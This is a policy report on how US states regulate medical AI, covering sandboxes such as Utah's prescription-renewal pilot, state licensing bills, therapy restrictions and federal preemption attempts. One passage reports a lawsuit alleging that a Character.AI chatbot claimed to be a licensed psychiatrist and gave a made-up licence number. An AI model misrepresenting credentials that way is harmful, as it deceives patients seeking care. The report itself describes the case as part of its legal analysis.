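| Manatt, 2025 | Bills affecting health care | Over 250 | 34 |
| Engine, 2026 session | All AI-related bills | More than 1,500 | No figure |
| Babwah Brennen, to 1 July 2026 | AI laws, without those on data centres | No figure | 109 |
| Tanner, to the end of July 2026 | Bills affecting health care | More than 280 | 33 |

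By MultiState's count, about one in eight AI bills became law in 2025. The rate for health care bills has been similar in both 2025 and 2026. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) has the closest count for licensed work. It reports that 27 states had considered 46 bills on AI in health care settings by July 2026, and that six of those states had enacted seven of the bills.

Sandboxes are even rarer. According to Manatt Health, seven states considered bills to create an AI sandbox or a similar programme in the first half of 2026. Only Connecticut passed one, and its law just requires officials to write a plan.

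### Wyoming's medical sandbox

Wyoming created a sandbox for medical technology in 2019, five years before Utah passed its AI act. The Wyoming Department of Health's *Medical Digital Innovation Sandbox Application for Waiver* (2021) describes the procedure. A company applies to the department, which forwards the application to the licensing board that enforces the rule the company wants waived. The board has 45 days to grant or deny the waiver. If the board grants it, a committee reviews the product and the department's director makes the final decision within 90 days of receiving the application.

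Wyoming's medical board can block a pilot that needs a waiver of its rules. Utah's medical board has no such power, and the Texas Medical Board has it only if the state's technology agency decides that the board regulates the company.

As introduced, the Wyoming Legislature's *Medical digital innovation sandbox* (2019) also contains useful safeguards. A company must post a bond of at least $10,000 to cover consumers' losses, and more if its product is riskier. It must warn customers that the product may not work as intended and that the state does not endorse it. When the test ends, the company has 60 days to wind down its service for existing customers, whereas Doctronic's relief in Utah would stop at once. A $10,000 bond would not pay for a long hospital stay, but the company also remains liable for damages.

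It is doubtful whether an AI that renews prescriptions would fit the scheme, which covers "medical digital assessment" products, a term the bill does not define. Doctronic's AI assesses patients, but it also issues an order. The bill lets boards waive licensing rules for physicians, nurses, psychologists and many other professions, but not for pharmacists. A Wyoming pharmacist who received an order from the AI would still have to decide whether it was a valid prescription.

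Official and press accounts differ on what Wyoming is doing. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce said Wyoming was preparing an AI sandbox. Six months later, the Associated Press listed Wyoming among states already waiving rules for AI. The 2019 act probably explains the discrepancy. Wyoming Statutes' *Medical digital innovation sandbox application; standards for approval; consumer protection bond* (2026) shows that the act is still in force, but there is no obvious public record of a company using it.

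The same Utah news release said Arizona had created an AI sandbox. Manatt Health instead lists Arizona's sandbox among about ten older state schemes that are not specific to AI. Many of these are for financial products, but some have since expanded. Kentucky, for example, opened its scheme to all industries in 2023, so an AI company might be able to apply there without a new law.

### Plans in Delaware and Connecticut

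Delaware is planning a sandbox for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its legislature asked the state's AI commission in 2025 to help draft it. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that it wanted to test the use of agents in corporate governance, an important subject in Delaware because many large American companies have their legal home there. According to Government Technology, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, told the commission, "We've realized that we have way more questions than any kind of answer." She suggested that an agent might raise money or buy companies, and asked whether the state should let one set up a company.

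Delaware has not yet established an AI sandbox, although Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI* counts it as the third state to have done so, after Utah and Texas. Delaware lawmakers have only ordered a draft bill. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the programme and needs a three-fifths vote in each house. The session ended four weeks later, and Manatt Health does not expect anyone to introduce the bill before the next session.

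Connecticut's plan is broader but further off. The state's economic development commissioner must recommend legislation by 1 January 2028 for a programme that would let companies test products temporarily under lighter licensing requirements, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an analysis of the bill written shortly before it passed. No pilot is likely to start before 2028. The commissioner must consult the public health commissioner, among others, but the plan's stated purpose is to make Connecticut a competitive place to develop and use AI.

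### Work that only a licensed person may do

While Delaware's commission was working on its sandbox, the state barred AI from being licensed in several medical professions. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 24 of the Delaware Code* (2026), which became law on 23 April, prohibits a "nonhuman entity" from holding a certificate to practise medicine or a licence as a nurse or physician assistant, and from using titles such as doctor, physician or registered nurse.

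The act rules out permanent licences for AI doctors, which lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa proposed in 2026, but it does not stop clinicians from using AI. It does not clearly rule out a pilot like Doctronic's either, because Utah never gave the software a licence.

Other states have restricted AI in mental health care. Laws that Colorado and Maine passed in 2026 draw heavily on one that Illinois adopted the year before, according to Manatt Health. Licensed professionals may use AI only for administrative or supporting tasks in therapy, and they remain responsible for whatever it produces. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make independent decisions about therapy, and they must review any treatment plan it writes.

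These provisions govern what a therapist may delegate. Vermont's law, in force since 17 June 2026, also covers companies. It bars them from offering mental health services to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a mental health professional provides the services or they are part of a study under a privacy board or an institutional review board, a committee that checks research on people for ethical problems. Vermont professionals may still use AI tools if the tools comply with federal privacy law and the professionals approve the services themselves.

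Vermont's exception for research allows something like a sandbox. A company could test an AI therapist on real patients, but it would first have to satisfy a research ethics committee. The study would also normally need a written plan for measuring results and each participant's informed consent. In Utah, by contrast, a company negotiates with officials whose job includes encouraging innovation.

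Lawmakers' focus on therapy follows publicity about chatbots that gave harmful answers or failed to recognise a mental health crisis. Prescription renewals have caused no comparable public alarm, which may explain why few states have written rules for them. Texas has a sandbox but still bars behaviour analysts from using AI as the sole basis for a treatment or an evaluation.

A state may not need a new law. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI companion service, under the state's existing Medical Practice Act. One of the company's chatbots allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up Pennsylvania licence number. The state argues that the company itself practised medicine without a licence, and it wants a court to stop the conduct without the state having to prove that a patient was harmed. No court had ruled on that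 argument when Manatt Health described the case in July. If Pennsylvania wins, other states could do the same under their own licensing laws, and a promise like the one Utah gave Doctronic would become more valuable to companies.

Colorado, Georgia and Idaho dealt with false credentials more directly, through new laws that forbid chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health care providers. Bills in several other states would have applied a similar ban to every licensed health profession, but none had passed by July 2026.

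### Duties to disclose and to manage risk

Many of the new laws let companies use AI but require them to tell people about it. In Louisiana and Rhode Island, health care providers must notify patients when AI records or documents a visit. Most chatbot laws that states passed in 2026 require operators to make clear that users are dealing with AI. Other laws require a person to take part in decisions. Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota, for instance, forbid health insurers to deny coverage based on AI alone.

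Colorado's more ambitious 2024 AI act would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their systems from discriminating unlawfully. Organisations that used high-risk systems would have had to manage the risks and assess the systems' impact. Lawmakers replaced the act in May 2026, after two attempts to delay or amend it and a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI. PYMNTS's description of Colorado as one of three states with sweeping duties of this kind for hospitals is therefore out of date.

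The new version covers automated technology that organisations use to make important decisions about people. It drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments, and generally lets organisations inform consumers through a notice on a public website. It also exempts FDA-regulated medical devices and most uses of AI by organisations covered by the federal health privacy law (HIPAA). The exemption for health organisations does not cover decisions about employment or which patients qualify for financial help.

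A renewal service that bills insurers would probably qualify for the HIPAA exemption in Colorado's act. A cash-only service might not, because HIPAA covers health care providers only if they conduct certain electronic transactions, such as submitting insurance claims. The act could therefore apply to a small cash-only service but not to a large hospital using the same software.

Colorado's retreat is part of a wider shift. Babwah Brennen described the "near total collapse" of broad rules against algorithmic discrimination in 2026, while laws on particular products and uses continued to spread.

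### An antidepressant in three states

A company offering a service like Doctronic's that renews only the antidepressant sertraline would generally have to follow the rules of the state where each patient is, so permission from Utah would not help it in Colorado or Vermont.

**Utah.** Sertraline is on the formularies of both Doctronic and Legion Health, so the state has already accepted it as suitable for a trial. The company could apply for an agreement and start with a clinician approving each order. If the results satisfied the AI office, the software could later place orders without that approval.

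**Colorado.** The state's therapy law probably would not apply to AI prescription renewals, because renewing a drug is not usually psychotherapy. But Colorado has no AI sandbox that would suspend the ordinary rules on who may prescribe. So the AI could collect the patient's history and draft the renewal, but a licensed prescriber would have to make the decision.

**Vermont.** The rules depend on whether continuing an antidepressant counts as a "mental health service". If it does, a mental health professional must review and approve the renewal, and the company could let the AI act alone only within an approved study, if at all. If it counts as ordinary medicine, the usual prescribing rules apply, as in Colorado, and the mental health law's research exception doesn't exempt the company from them.

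The company could build three versions of the service, or one version in which a clinician approves every order in all three states. The single version would be simpler but would lose most of the savings expected from the AI.

These choices affect patients' access to medication and their safety. A patient in Vermont who cannot get an appointment may run out of sertraline, and stopping it suddenly can cause dizziness, anxiety or a relapse. Utah may eventually let patients renew it within minutes at any hour, but no clinician would be there to notice if a patient's answers suggested mania, which antidepressants can worsen.

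So far, Utah differs less from the other two states in practice than in law. On 4 November 2026, Tanner reported that Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request. Patients in Utah had a new way to ask for a renewal, but a person still made the final decision, as in the other two states.

### The case for letting states differ

The strongest argument for variation among states is that nobody yet knows which rules work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* argues that governments will have to change many laws to get the benefits of medical AI, and that legislatures are slow to do it. Trying a new arrangement in a sandbox first is often easier. If Utah allows AI renewals and Colorado does not, researchers can in principle compare what happens to patients in the two states.

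That comparison would need data that nobody is collecting. Utah's pilot has no comparison group even within the state, and fewer than 600 renewals in nine months would be too few to show up in statewide figures on hospital visits. States can still learn from one another's drafting mistakes. A state that copies Utah now can ban liability disclaimers in its first contract, whereas Utah added its ban only after the problem with Doctronic's terms of service came to light.

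Differences between state rules can also limit harm. About 1% of Americans live in Utah, so a serious fault in Doctronic's software would affect far fewer people there than it would under national approval. This protection weakens if other states follow Utah and approve the same software, because the same fault would then reach patients in all of them.

Some state also has to go first, which is politically risky. "Whoever goes first is going to take the slings and arrows," Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, which wrote the template for the Idaho and Iowa bills, told the Associated Press. A single national rule would probably have to wait until most politicians were comfortable with AI prescribing, but one willing state can start a trial.

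A state where patients wait months for a doctor may also reasonably accept more risk from AI than one with plenty of clinicians. These preferences do not follow party lines closely. Babwah Brennen found that 61% of states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control had enacted AI laws by July 2026, and that both parties were passing more laws on mental health and professional licensing.

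### The case against

Companies complain mainly about cost. Engine argues that the main problem for start-ups is inconsistency between states, more than any single rule, because a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. Health care providers face the same problem. PYMNTS reported that lawyers at Husch Blackwell warned them of a "fragmented and highly varied regulatory landscape".

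An applicant to Wyoming's scheme pays $500, posts a bond of at least $10,000, and must be a Wyoming company with a physical presence in the state beyond a registered office. If all 50 states copied those terms, a company operating nationally would pay $25,000 in fees and post at least $500,000 in bonds. A well-funded company could afford that, but setting up 50 local companies with 50 premises and persuading 50 medical boards would be much harder.

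Patients in small states could lose the most. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, told Tanner that companies facing 50 different frameworks may decide that smaller states are "not worth it". CHAI's members and Engine's start-ups would benefit from uniform rules, but the argument is plausible. Wyoming has fewer than 600,000 people and a strict entry procedure, and there is no sign of a queue to use its sandbox.

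Critics also fear that companies will choose the state with the most lenient rules. Daniel Aaron of the University of Utah's law school told the Associated Press that companies may gain in the short term by letting the technology "go beyond the evidence", at the risk of losing public trust later. There is little evidence yet that companies are choosing states for their leniency. A company also cannot use Utah's permission to treat patients elsewhere, so one state's lenient rules are less useful to it than lenient company law would be.

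The greater risk may be that states compete to attract companies. Connecticut, in its instructions to its commissioner, treats a sandbox partly as a tool of economic development. An official who has to attract AI companies will find it harder to demand a comparison group or a 98% pass mark if a neighbouring state does not.

The last objection is that different state standards could be unfair to patients. Anderson asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he told Tanner. If one state settled on 95% and another on 70%, the algorithm could be wrong in 50 of every 1,000 cases in the first state and 300 in the second. Most patients would not know which standard applied to them.

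Some critics think the states are moving too fast. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) argues that lawmakers have had little chance to study the costs and benefits of regulating such a new technology. That is a fair criticism of many bills, but it is also a reason to run small, well-measured trials before writing permanent rules.

### Do states share what they learn?

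States can read one another's documents, but they show little sign of formal cooperation. Utah publishes its agreements and some of its results, but Texas must keep confidential much of what its participants report. No state appears to recognise another's AI pilots yet.

Wyoming's 2019 bill lets the health department make agreements with regulators in other states, or abroad, so that companies in one sandbox can operate in another. Visiting companies would still have to meet Wyoming's standards. Connecticut's commissioner must contact other states' programmes and assess whether a reciprocal multistate scheme is feasible. Manatt recommends that states align their sandboxes so that they can recognise one another's approvals, and CHAI is working with states to make their rules more consistent.

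Recognition would save companies money, but states would learn nothing new from recognition alone. It could also let a pilot bypass scrutiny. If a state accepted Doctronic because Utah had, its own medical board might have no more say than Utah's did in 2025.

Pooling results would be more useful. By the rule of three, 600 harmless renewals in one state can only rule out a rate of serious harm above 0.5%. Five states with 600 harmless renewals each could together lower that limit to 0.1%, but only if all five test the same version of the software on similar drugs and look equally hard for injuries.

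In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026), Anderson also says the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that the tools work, more than it is policy. States could start with a common monthly report that gives the software version, the drugs involved, the number of requests, each reviewer's decision and any later hospital visits. Utah could try the format first on its three renewal pilots.

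## What could follow when a sandbox ends?

The sections of law behind Utah's AI agreements apparently lapse on 1 July 2027. Six weeks later, an older Utah sandbox, for legal services, will expire unless the state's Supreme Court renews it. That sandbox has run since 2020, so it offers some evidence of what a state learns from such a trial and does afterwards.

### Utah's sandbox for legal services

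With a few exceptions, only lawyers may practise law in Utah, and they generally may not share ownership of a firm with non-lawyers. In August 2020, the Utah Supreme Court, which regulates the profession, began letting approved organisations break these rules under supervision. It wanted to know whether this would help people who go without legal services. The court first set a two-year term for the programme, then extended it to seven years.

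*An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) gives the fullest figures. Its publisher, IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, had a stake in the result because it also published the 2019 proposal on which the court largely based the sandbox.

| Date | Applications so far | Authorised organisations | Services so far |
|---|---|---|---|
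| October 2020 | 31 | 11 | No figure |
| December 2021 | 59 | 33 | 12,721 |
| July 2022 | 79 | 42 | 24,977 |
| January 2024 | 105 | 51 | 76,216 |

The sandbox was less radical than these totals suggest. Lawyers, their employees or document software with a lawyer's involvement provided 79% of the services. The court authorised only one organisation to work with little or no lawyer involvement, and that organisation withdrew without launching.

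By January 2024, the court's innovation office had received 14 complaints, or about one for every 5,400 services. (The evaluation gives one in 4,011, which would mean 19 complaints.) Nine of the 14 alleged a harm the office tracked, such as a wrong legal result or an unnecessary purchase. Three audits found no substantial harm.

These numbers are reassuring but weak evidence, because clients often cannot recognise poor legal work. End-of-life planning was the most common service in 15 of the first 18 months with data, and a badly drafted will may cause no visible trouble until the client dies. Nobody collects comparable figures on ordinary lawyers.

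### How the court tightened the rules

In March 2023, the court narrowed the sandbox to services aimed at unmet legal needs. It also moved its administration to the Utah State Bar, the lawyers' professional body, and introduced fees. It later required participants to have a connection to Utah. The office had stopped accepting applications, and in September 2024 the court told it to resume its paused work and recommend what to do about participants that did not meet the new criteria.

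Few participants seem to remain. The Utah State Bar's *Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation Customer Feedback Form* lists seven organisations, but one of them, Rasa Legal, has since left.

The Utah Supreme Court has also set up an Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform to recommend what should replace the sandbox. In its interim report, included in the *Full Committee Meeting* (2026) papers, the committee complained that some out-of-state companies had used the relaxed rules to market themselves. It also found that no firm with non-lawyer owners had shown a measurable effect on access to justice. In April 2026, the members studying ownership agreed that the evidence of a direct effect was insufficient, according to the committee's *Rule 5.4 Meeting Minutes* (2026).

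The last part of *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2026) is more positive. It estimates that the sandbox produced $1.17 to $1.71 in social value for every dollar invested over its first three years. But the estimate relies on assumed dollar values for benefits that have no market price, so it is weaker evidence than a measured rise in the number of people getting legal help.

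The technology group of the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform has drafted a permanent rule for AI. The draft, dated 26 August 2026 and included in the committee's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026) papers, would exempt legal software from the ban on unlicensed practice of law if it displays warnings that it is not a lawyer, that what users tell it is not privileged, and that it can make mistakes. Users would keep any right to sue. Texas has a similar law, and Colorado has a three-year policy of not prosecuting legal technology companies that meet certain conditions.

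The group based this proposal mostly on events outside the sandbox. Capable legal AI arrived about five years after the sandbox opened, and the public began using it without anyone applying for permission. The group does not want the court to keep the sandbox open for a hypothetical AI lawyer. It suggests that the court could work with the AI office if a company seeks a licence for one.

### What carries over to medicine

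The legal sandbox delivered more than 120 services for every renewal Doctronic's AI had completed by September 2026, but nobody had collected the data needed to tell whether access had improved. The technology group advises other states to design their data systems before opening a sandbox, with help from outside experts. Utah's prescribing pilots have no comparison group, so it may also be impossible to tell whether they improved access.

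The group also concluded that the legal sandbox's two full-time employees were too few. It said the AI office had five staff, which is not many for the roughly 40 proposals waiting in June.

Cornett and colleagues found that some organisations hesitated to take part in a sandbox because they could not tell whether temporary permission would lead to a permanent licence. Doctronic faces similar uncertainty because its original contract cannot run past October 2027.

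A rule based on warnings would work poorly if carried over from legal AI to prescription renewals. Anyone can ask a chatbot to draft a letter to a landlord and then send it, so Utah has little control over legal AI beyond requiring honest labels. But a pharmacy needs a valid order before it can dispense lisinopril, so the state can check the AI at that point. Utah has also restricted medical disclaimers by barring companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability.

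The two sandboxes also differ in who can make their results permanent. Utah's Supreme Court writes the state's rules on practising law and can turn a successful trial into a rule itself. The AI office has to persuade the legislature to pass a law, which must still fit with federal rules on drugs and devices.

### The AI office's four models

In June 2026, the AI office asked the medical board to help assess four long-term ways to regulate medical AI, which the State of Utah slides call "regulatory hypotheses". The slides describe each only briefly, so the table adds details based on how similar arrangements usually work.

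| Model | Admitting the AI | Supervising it | Removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative practice | A physician agrees to work with it, within limits set by law | The physician sets its protocol and checks its work | The physician ends the arrangement, or the state bars it |
| Physician licensure | The FDA evaluates its training, then it completes a "digital residency" | The state monitors the residency, and the licensing division enforces the rules afterwards | The division suspends or revokes the licence |
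| Clinical trial framework | Reviewers approve a study plan and patients consent | Researchers compare results and watch for harm | The trial stops at its planned end, or earlier if patients are being harmed |
| AI lifecycle management | The developer shows that a particular version works | The state tracks injuries, bias and changes in performance | The state restricts the AI or requires a return to an earlier version |

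Collaborative practice would change the least. States have long let nurse practitioners prescribe under agreements with physicians, and many later stopped requiring the agreements. If Doctronic's AI renewed Ellen's lisinopril under such an agreement, an identifiable physician would be responsible for the protocol. But a physician can meaningfully supervise only so many cases. The Associated Press reported that Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz hopes AI will let doctors manage thousands more patients than they can today. At that scale, supervision could amount to little more than signing off.

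The digital residency is modelled on medical training, in which new doctors treat patients under supervision for several years and gradually gain independence. Doctronic's three phases already resemble a short residency. The first step of the model may be harder, because it relies on the FDA to evaluate the AI's training, and by July 2026 the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot.

A clinical trial would supply the missing comparison group, but a successful trial gives a company no right to continue. Lifecycle management would catch a system that deteriorates after an update, but deciding which systems may start would require another test.

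The four models therefore work better as stages than as alternatives. A state could run a trial, license a system that does well, require collaboration with a physician for riskier drugs, and monitor every version for as long as patients use it.

Utah does not seem ready to choose what will follow its sandbox. The draft bill for its 2027 session would still require a regulatory mitigation agreement for any AI that acts before a clinician reviews its output.

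### The Cicero template

Lawmakers in other states have tried to go straight to licensing. Many of their bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. The institute published its *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) in January and a second version, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), on 17 August.

The template creates a new kind of health care provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". The licence belongs to the company that operates the AI. Whether a company needs one depends on how independently its AI acts and how serious the patient's condition is:

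- AI that acts fully on its own always needs a licence.
- AI that acts under a clinician's supervision needs one unless it provides only preventive care and orders no drugs, tests or devices.
- AI that gives advice needs one only if people rely on it in place of a clinician's judgment in a critical or urgent condition.

Under these rules, Doctronic might not need a licence for the first phase of its Utah pilot, in which a physician makes the final decision about a chronic condition. It would need one from the second phase onwards. A licensed AI could order any prescription drug within its approved scope except controlled substances.

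Every new company would normally start with a provisional licence lasting at least two years. During that time, the state could limit the number of patients, the area or the conditions treated, and require physicians to review a set number of cases. To gain a full licence, the company would have to show that its AI performs at least as well as a reasonably careful clinician in the same field. It could apply to finish the provisional period early if it had clearly met the benchmarks.

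The template's financial and ethical requirements are stricter than Utah's in several ways. A company must post a bond of at least $50,000 and carry malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, adjusted for the number of patients. It must also have a plan for transferring patients' data within 72 hours if it closes. It may not advertise during care, whereas Utah lets Nolla Health advertise to people using its AI. The template also establishes a provider–patient relationship whenever a patient reasonably relies on the AI's care, which would have overridden Doctronic's old terms of service.

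Other parts of the template favour companies. Once an application is complete, the agency has 90 days to decide, or 120 if it needs an ethics review. If the agency misses the deadline, the company receives a temporary licence for up to 90 days after swearing that it meets the minimum requirements. Utah's legal sandbox had long delays because it lacked staff. Under the template, an agency with the same problem could end up licensing AI before it had finished examining it.

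Limits on patient numbers and location might also have little effect, because they do not apply to a patient who consents, has a physician's referral or attestation, and lives in an area with a shortage of health professionals. Most of Utah's counties would qualify at least in part. But the exception does not cancel a requirement for physicians to review the AI's decisions.

A medical board would also struggle to intervene. The template bars other licensing boards from restricting a licensed AI service. It creates a nine-member advisory board with four clinicians, one member of the public and four experts in fields such as technology, ethics and patient safety. Any general rule that materially restricts what AI may do needs six votes, so the clinicians and the public member together would be one vote short. During the provisional period, the template also caps damages for pain and suffering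 if the company has substantially complied with the law, except in cases such as gross negligence.

### What happened to the bills

The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* (2026) proposed a "board of autonomous medical practice" and a licence with the same name as Cicero's. Iowa Public Radio (2026) reported that a Cicero lobbyist was the only person to speak in favour at a hearing in March. Dennis Tibben, a lobbyist for the Iowa Independent Physician Group, said that a trained person should serve as a "safety check", especially while the models are so new.

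Idaho's House Bill 945 would have created a similar board with 11 members chosen by the governor. The bill also included a sandbox and a liability waiver, according to BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service. Some free-market conservatives opposed it for a different reason than the doctors did. In *House Bill 945*, an analysis for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, Miller (2026) rated the bill −6, partly because it would create a new government board and licensing scheme.

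There is no sign that either bill had become law by December 2026. Neither legislature carries unfinished bills over into 2027, so supporters would have to introduce them again.

The idea may spread anyway. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for mostly conservative state lawmakers, has posted a draft *Clinical AI Services Act* with the same title and introductory text as the bill in Cicero's August template. Posting the draft doesn't mean ALEC has endorsed it, since its members and board vote later. *Healthcare workers warn*, from AFT, a union that represents teachers and nurses, names Montana as a possible next target.

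### The case for a licence

Cicero argues that patients will use medical AI whatever lawmakers do, and that a licence would at least make somebody accountable for it. Experience with legal AI supports the first claim. The second is plausible because a state that licenses a company can inspect it, require insurance and suspend it under published rules, whereas Utah negotiates those terms one contract at a time.

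A licence could also change who pays. Insurers usually pay licensed providers, so companies without a licence have to charge patients directly or sell their software to existing clinics, according to Cicero. Doctronic and Legion Health charge patients directly. The template would stop insurers from refusing to cover a service solely because a licensed AI provided it. That could help patients who cannot pay cash, but it would also give companies a reason to seek licences before the evidence is good.

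Cicero compares AI with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who started under close supervision and gained independence as experience accumulated. The comparison supports starting AI under supervision but is less helpful in deciding when to end that supervision, because those professionals had already passed standard exams and trained alongside the clinicians who would judge them.

### Can a state license software like a clinician?

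An exam result is a less lasting guide to an AI than to a doctor, because a company can replace its AI overnight. Cicero would make companies keep a record of each version for two years, report on performance annually and face suspension if results worsen. The records would let investigators replay a decision after an injury. But the rule exempts parts that the company cannot access, such as another developer's general-purpose language model, which could be the most important part of many medical chatbots. An annual report could also arrive months after a bad update, so a state would do better to require new tests before each major change.

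A fault in licensed software could affect every user on the same day, whereas a careless doctor can harm only the patients that doctor sees. Supporters can fairly reply that one correction would also reach every user, and that a state can study thousands of an AI's decisions more easily than those of thousands of doctors. But the insurance has to grow with the service. The template's example is $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, which four successful claims of $1 million would exceed.

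Companies will also want to sell the same system in many states. Under the template, a state would accept a full licence from another state, normally without a new provisional period, unless the other state's rules are materially weaker, the company is in trouble there, or the company wants more autonomy for its system than that state allowed. This would spare companies repeated trials, but it could also spread one state's mistake to others. According to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, Bergman, a University of Pennsylvania researcher, would instead have a new federal office certify autonomous medical AI against a performance standard, with developers' fees paying for it.

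The objection about discipline is harder to answer. Doctors have a reason to be careful that software lacks, because losing their licence would end their career. Under the template, the state disciplines the company, which can lose its licence and its bond. States already license organisations such as hospitals and pharmacies, and revoking an AI company's licence would stop every copy of its software in the state at once.

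But hospitals and pharmacies also employ licensed people who are accountable for their own decisions. A fully autonomous AI service would need a physician as medical director, but under the template, that role alone does not make the director professionally liable for what the AI does. The owners could also close the company and sell its model to another firm. A state could reduce that risk by recording which model each company uses and refusing to license a model if another company had lost its licence for operating it.

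All of these safeguards depend on a benchmark that does not yet exist. The template requires AI to do at least as well as a careful clinician, but there are few precise national data on how carefully clinicians handle renewals. A state would have to collect those data before it could license an AI on that basis.

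## Could the federal government override or replace the state experiments?

Congress could end Utah's sandbox by passing a law, but most of its recent proposals target state laws that restrict AI, and a sandbox relaxes restrictions. Federal agencies have started their own trials of medical AI. Those trials could clarify whether software like Doctronic's needs to be authorized as a medical device, but they can't determine who may practise medicine in Utah.

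### Why an executive order cannot repeal a state law

Under the U.S. Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can name the state laws it wants to override. Courts can also find a conflict that Congress did not mention, for example when nobody could obey both laws. A federal agency can override state law with a rule, but only if Congress gave it the power to make that rule.

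A president has no general power to override or replace the state experiments alone, because an executive order only directs federal officials to use powers they already have. IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI* made this point after President Trump signed an order on state AI laws in December 2025. The order does not invalidate any state law, give the Justice Department new powers or make state rules easier to challenge.

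### The moratorium that failed

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI regulations for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried again in the autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt had also failed by mid-December, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025).

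The House text would probably have spared Utah's sandbox, because it exempted laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI. It did not specifically exempt professional licensing, but ordinary licensing rules might have qualified under a separate exemption for general laws that treated AI the same as comparable systems. A law written specifically for AI, such as Illinois's limits on its use in therapy, probably would not have qualified.

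### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), relies mainly on lawsuits and money. It required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*.

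A state with a law on that list is supposed to lose the part of its federal broadband money that is not for building networks. Agencies may attach similar conditions to other grants, which could total billions of dollars according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposes the order. A state that already has an offending law could keep a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it receives the money. This would resemble Utah's agreement with Doctronic, except that the state would be making its promise to the federal government.

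In court, the government's main argument concerns interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and judges have inferred that a state may not discriminate against that trade or burden it too heavily. The Center for American Progress traces the AI version of the argument to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The argument faces an obstacle in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California law on pork merely because it affected farmers in other states.

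The order describes only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado has since replaced that law, which was the original target of a lawsuit by xAI.

A challenge to Utah's sandbox would make little sense under this policy, because the agreements cover patients in Utah and burden only companies that choose to sign them. The order also lets the Commerce Department identify state laws that promote AI innovation, and Utah's sandbox law would be an obvious candidate. But the order penalises a state for any law listed as conflicting with the policy, so Utah could still lose federal money over another AI law, such as its standards for mental health chatbots.

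The order asks White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws, except those on child safety, computing infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. It does not mention professional licensing, but the advisers may add other exemptions, including one for licensing.

### The drafts of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft AI framework that would override some state laws for three years. The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained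 this requirement did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The draft House bill would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That ban probably wouldn't cover the sandbox or the licensing rules, because they govern the use of a finished system to treat patients. It would be more likely to cover a pilot condition on how a company may train its model.

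A Senate draft from September looks broader. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The effect on Utah would depend on how the final bill defined a state AI law.

A careless definition of which state laws are pre-empted could hurt the companies that pre-emption is meant to help. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act is plainly a law about AI, whereas the state's ban on unlicensed practice applies to everyone. If Congress overrode the act but not the ban, Doctronic would lose its protection and still be subject to the ban. An exemption for professional licensing could have the same result if it preserved the licensing rules but not the state's power to relax them for AI.

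Neither draft seems close to becoming law. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus among lawmakers and a president still opposed to regulation. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, saw more willingness to regulate AI than before but no quick route to a law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, argues that the November elections will not end the variation among states but could lead to a federal standard. Any bill still pending on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

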